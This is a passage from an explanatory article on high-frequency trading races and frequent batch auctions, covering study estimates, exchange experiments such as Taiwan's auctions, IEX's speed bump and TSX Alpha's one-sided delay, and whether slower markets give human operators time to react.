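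"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" examines the E-mini and the index fund SPY. When the price of one moved, traders could briefly profit by trading the other before its price caught up. Firms spent heavily on speed, and the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same.

In the earlier example of a race, a market maker was still offering shares at £10.00 when they had become worth £10.02. If it offers 1,000 shares, losing the race costs it £20. In a batch auction, the exchange waits until the interval ends and adds up all the orders:

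| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| £10.01 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| £10.02 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| £10.03 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

More shares can trade at £10.02 than at any other price, so everyone trades at that price. The market maker was too slow to change its offer but still receives £10.02, because the rivals had to outbid one another and gained nothing by arriving first.

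Speed still matters just before an auction closes. If auctions are a tenth of a second apart, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds, which happens one time in 10,000.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that such races cost investors about 0.005% of the value they trade, or 50p on £10,000, and that ending the races would lower the cost of liquidity by 17%. The estimate assumes that nothing else about trading would get worse. Budish co-wrote both this study and the proposal.

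### What happened where exchanges tried it

Taiwan's stock exchange ran on repeated auctions for many years, most recently every five seconds, before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. The pandemic crash came in the same month, so a simple comparison of trading before and after would reveal little about the effect of the switch. The earlier system shows that a large market can operate with auctions far less frequent than the ones Budish and colleagues suggest.

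Since 2015, the exchange operator Cboe has run auctions in Europe that last no more than a tenth of a second, alongside continuous trading. The auctions grew quickly in 2018, after new rules limited trading in dark pools. Some users had therefore lost another way to trade and may not have been looking for protection from faster firms.

Other exchanges have kept continuous trading but added a short delay. The US exchange IEX passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. During that time IEX can update certain orders that follow the best price on other exchanges, before a faster trader can trade against them at an outdated price. IEX still operates but handles only a small share of US trading. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

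Some delays apply to only one side. From 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha held most orders for one to three milliseconds but exempted a type of order that market makers use to post their offers. The market makers could therefore cancel or change their prices before a delayed order arrived. Two studies disagree about the effects:

- In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha gained, while trading became more costly on other exchanges.
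- In *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), Bank of Canada researchers found no effect on trading costs across the market.

Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar one-sided delay of four milliseconds at Cboe's EDGA exchange because Cboe had not shown that the delay would be fair to traders.

These experiences support the common objection that one exchange can't slow the market by itself. If traders prefer immediate execution, they go elsewhere, and liquidity goes with them. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges also have little reason to try, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. Regulators could impose batch auctions on every exchange at once, but they would then have no comparable market for judging whether the change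 had worked.

A market maker that buys shares in one auction also risks a price change if it has to wait for another auction to sell the matching futures. Neither delays nor auctions would apply to the over-the-counter markets that worry Adrian, because no exchange collects the orders there.

### Whether a slower market helps a person

Batch auctions limit how often trading programs can react to one another, because each round of reactions has to wait for the next auction's result. On a continuous exchange, the fastest programs take about 180 microseconds to react, so they could get through ten rounds of a cascade in about two milliseconds.

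The table shows how long ten rounds would take. The last column gives a rough measure of the risk of waiting, based on the typical price movement between auctions for a $50 share whose price varies by 30% a year.

| Time between auctions | Time for ten rounds | Typical price movement while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous trading) | 2 milliseconds | Almost nothing |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 0.2 cents |
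| 1 second | 10 seconds | 0.6 cents |
| 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 2 cents |

With auctions every tenth of a second, the cascade would last one second, roughly the time a person takes to notice a signal and react. An operator who needs 100 seconds would need auctions ten seconds apart. The price would then typically move as much between auctions as the two-cent gap that provided the market maker's income in an earlier example. The market maker would probably widen the gap, and investors would pay more every day for protection against a rare event.

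Short auctions would have helped even less in the slower part of the 2010 crash. The fund's algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so it would have sold at about the same pace with ten auctions a second. If the auctions had discouraged high-frequency traders from trading contracts back and forth, volume would have been lower and the algorithm would have sold more slowly, but nobody has shown how large that effect would be.

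Slowing trading by less than a second therefore mainly removes the race to trade first. This can still help operators indirectly. When a few microseconds decide who wins, every pre-trade check makes a firm lose some trades, so its engineers have a reason to keep the checks few and simple. If the exchange waits a tenth of a second before each auction, a check that takes 50 microseconds loses the firm almost no trades. The firm could then add up all its programs' positions before each auction and block any order that would take the total past a limit.

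An exchange that runs batch auctions could also give people time to act. If an auction would produce a price 5% below the last one, the exchange's system could keep collecting orders for five minutes before setting the price. But London's circuit breakers already do much the same with continuous trading, so this benefit doesn't require moving the whole market to batch auctions.
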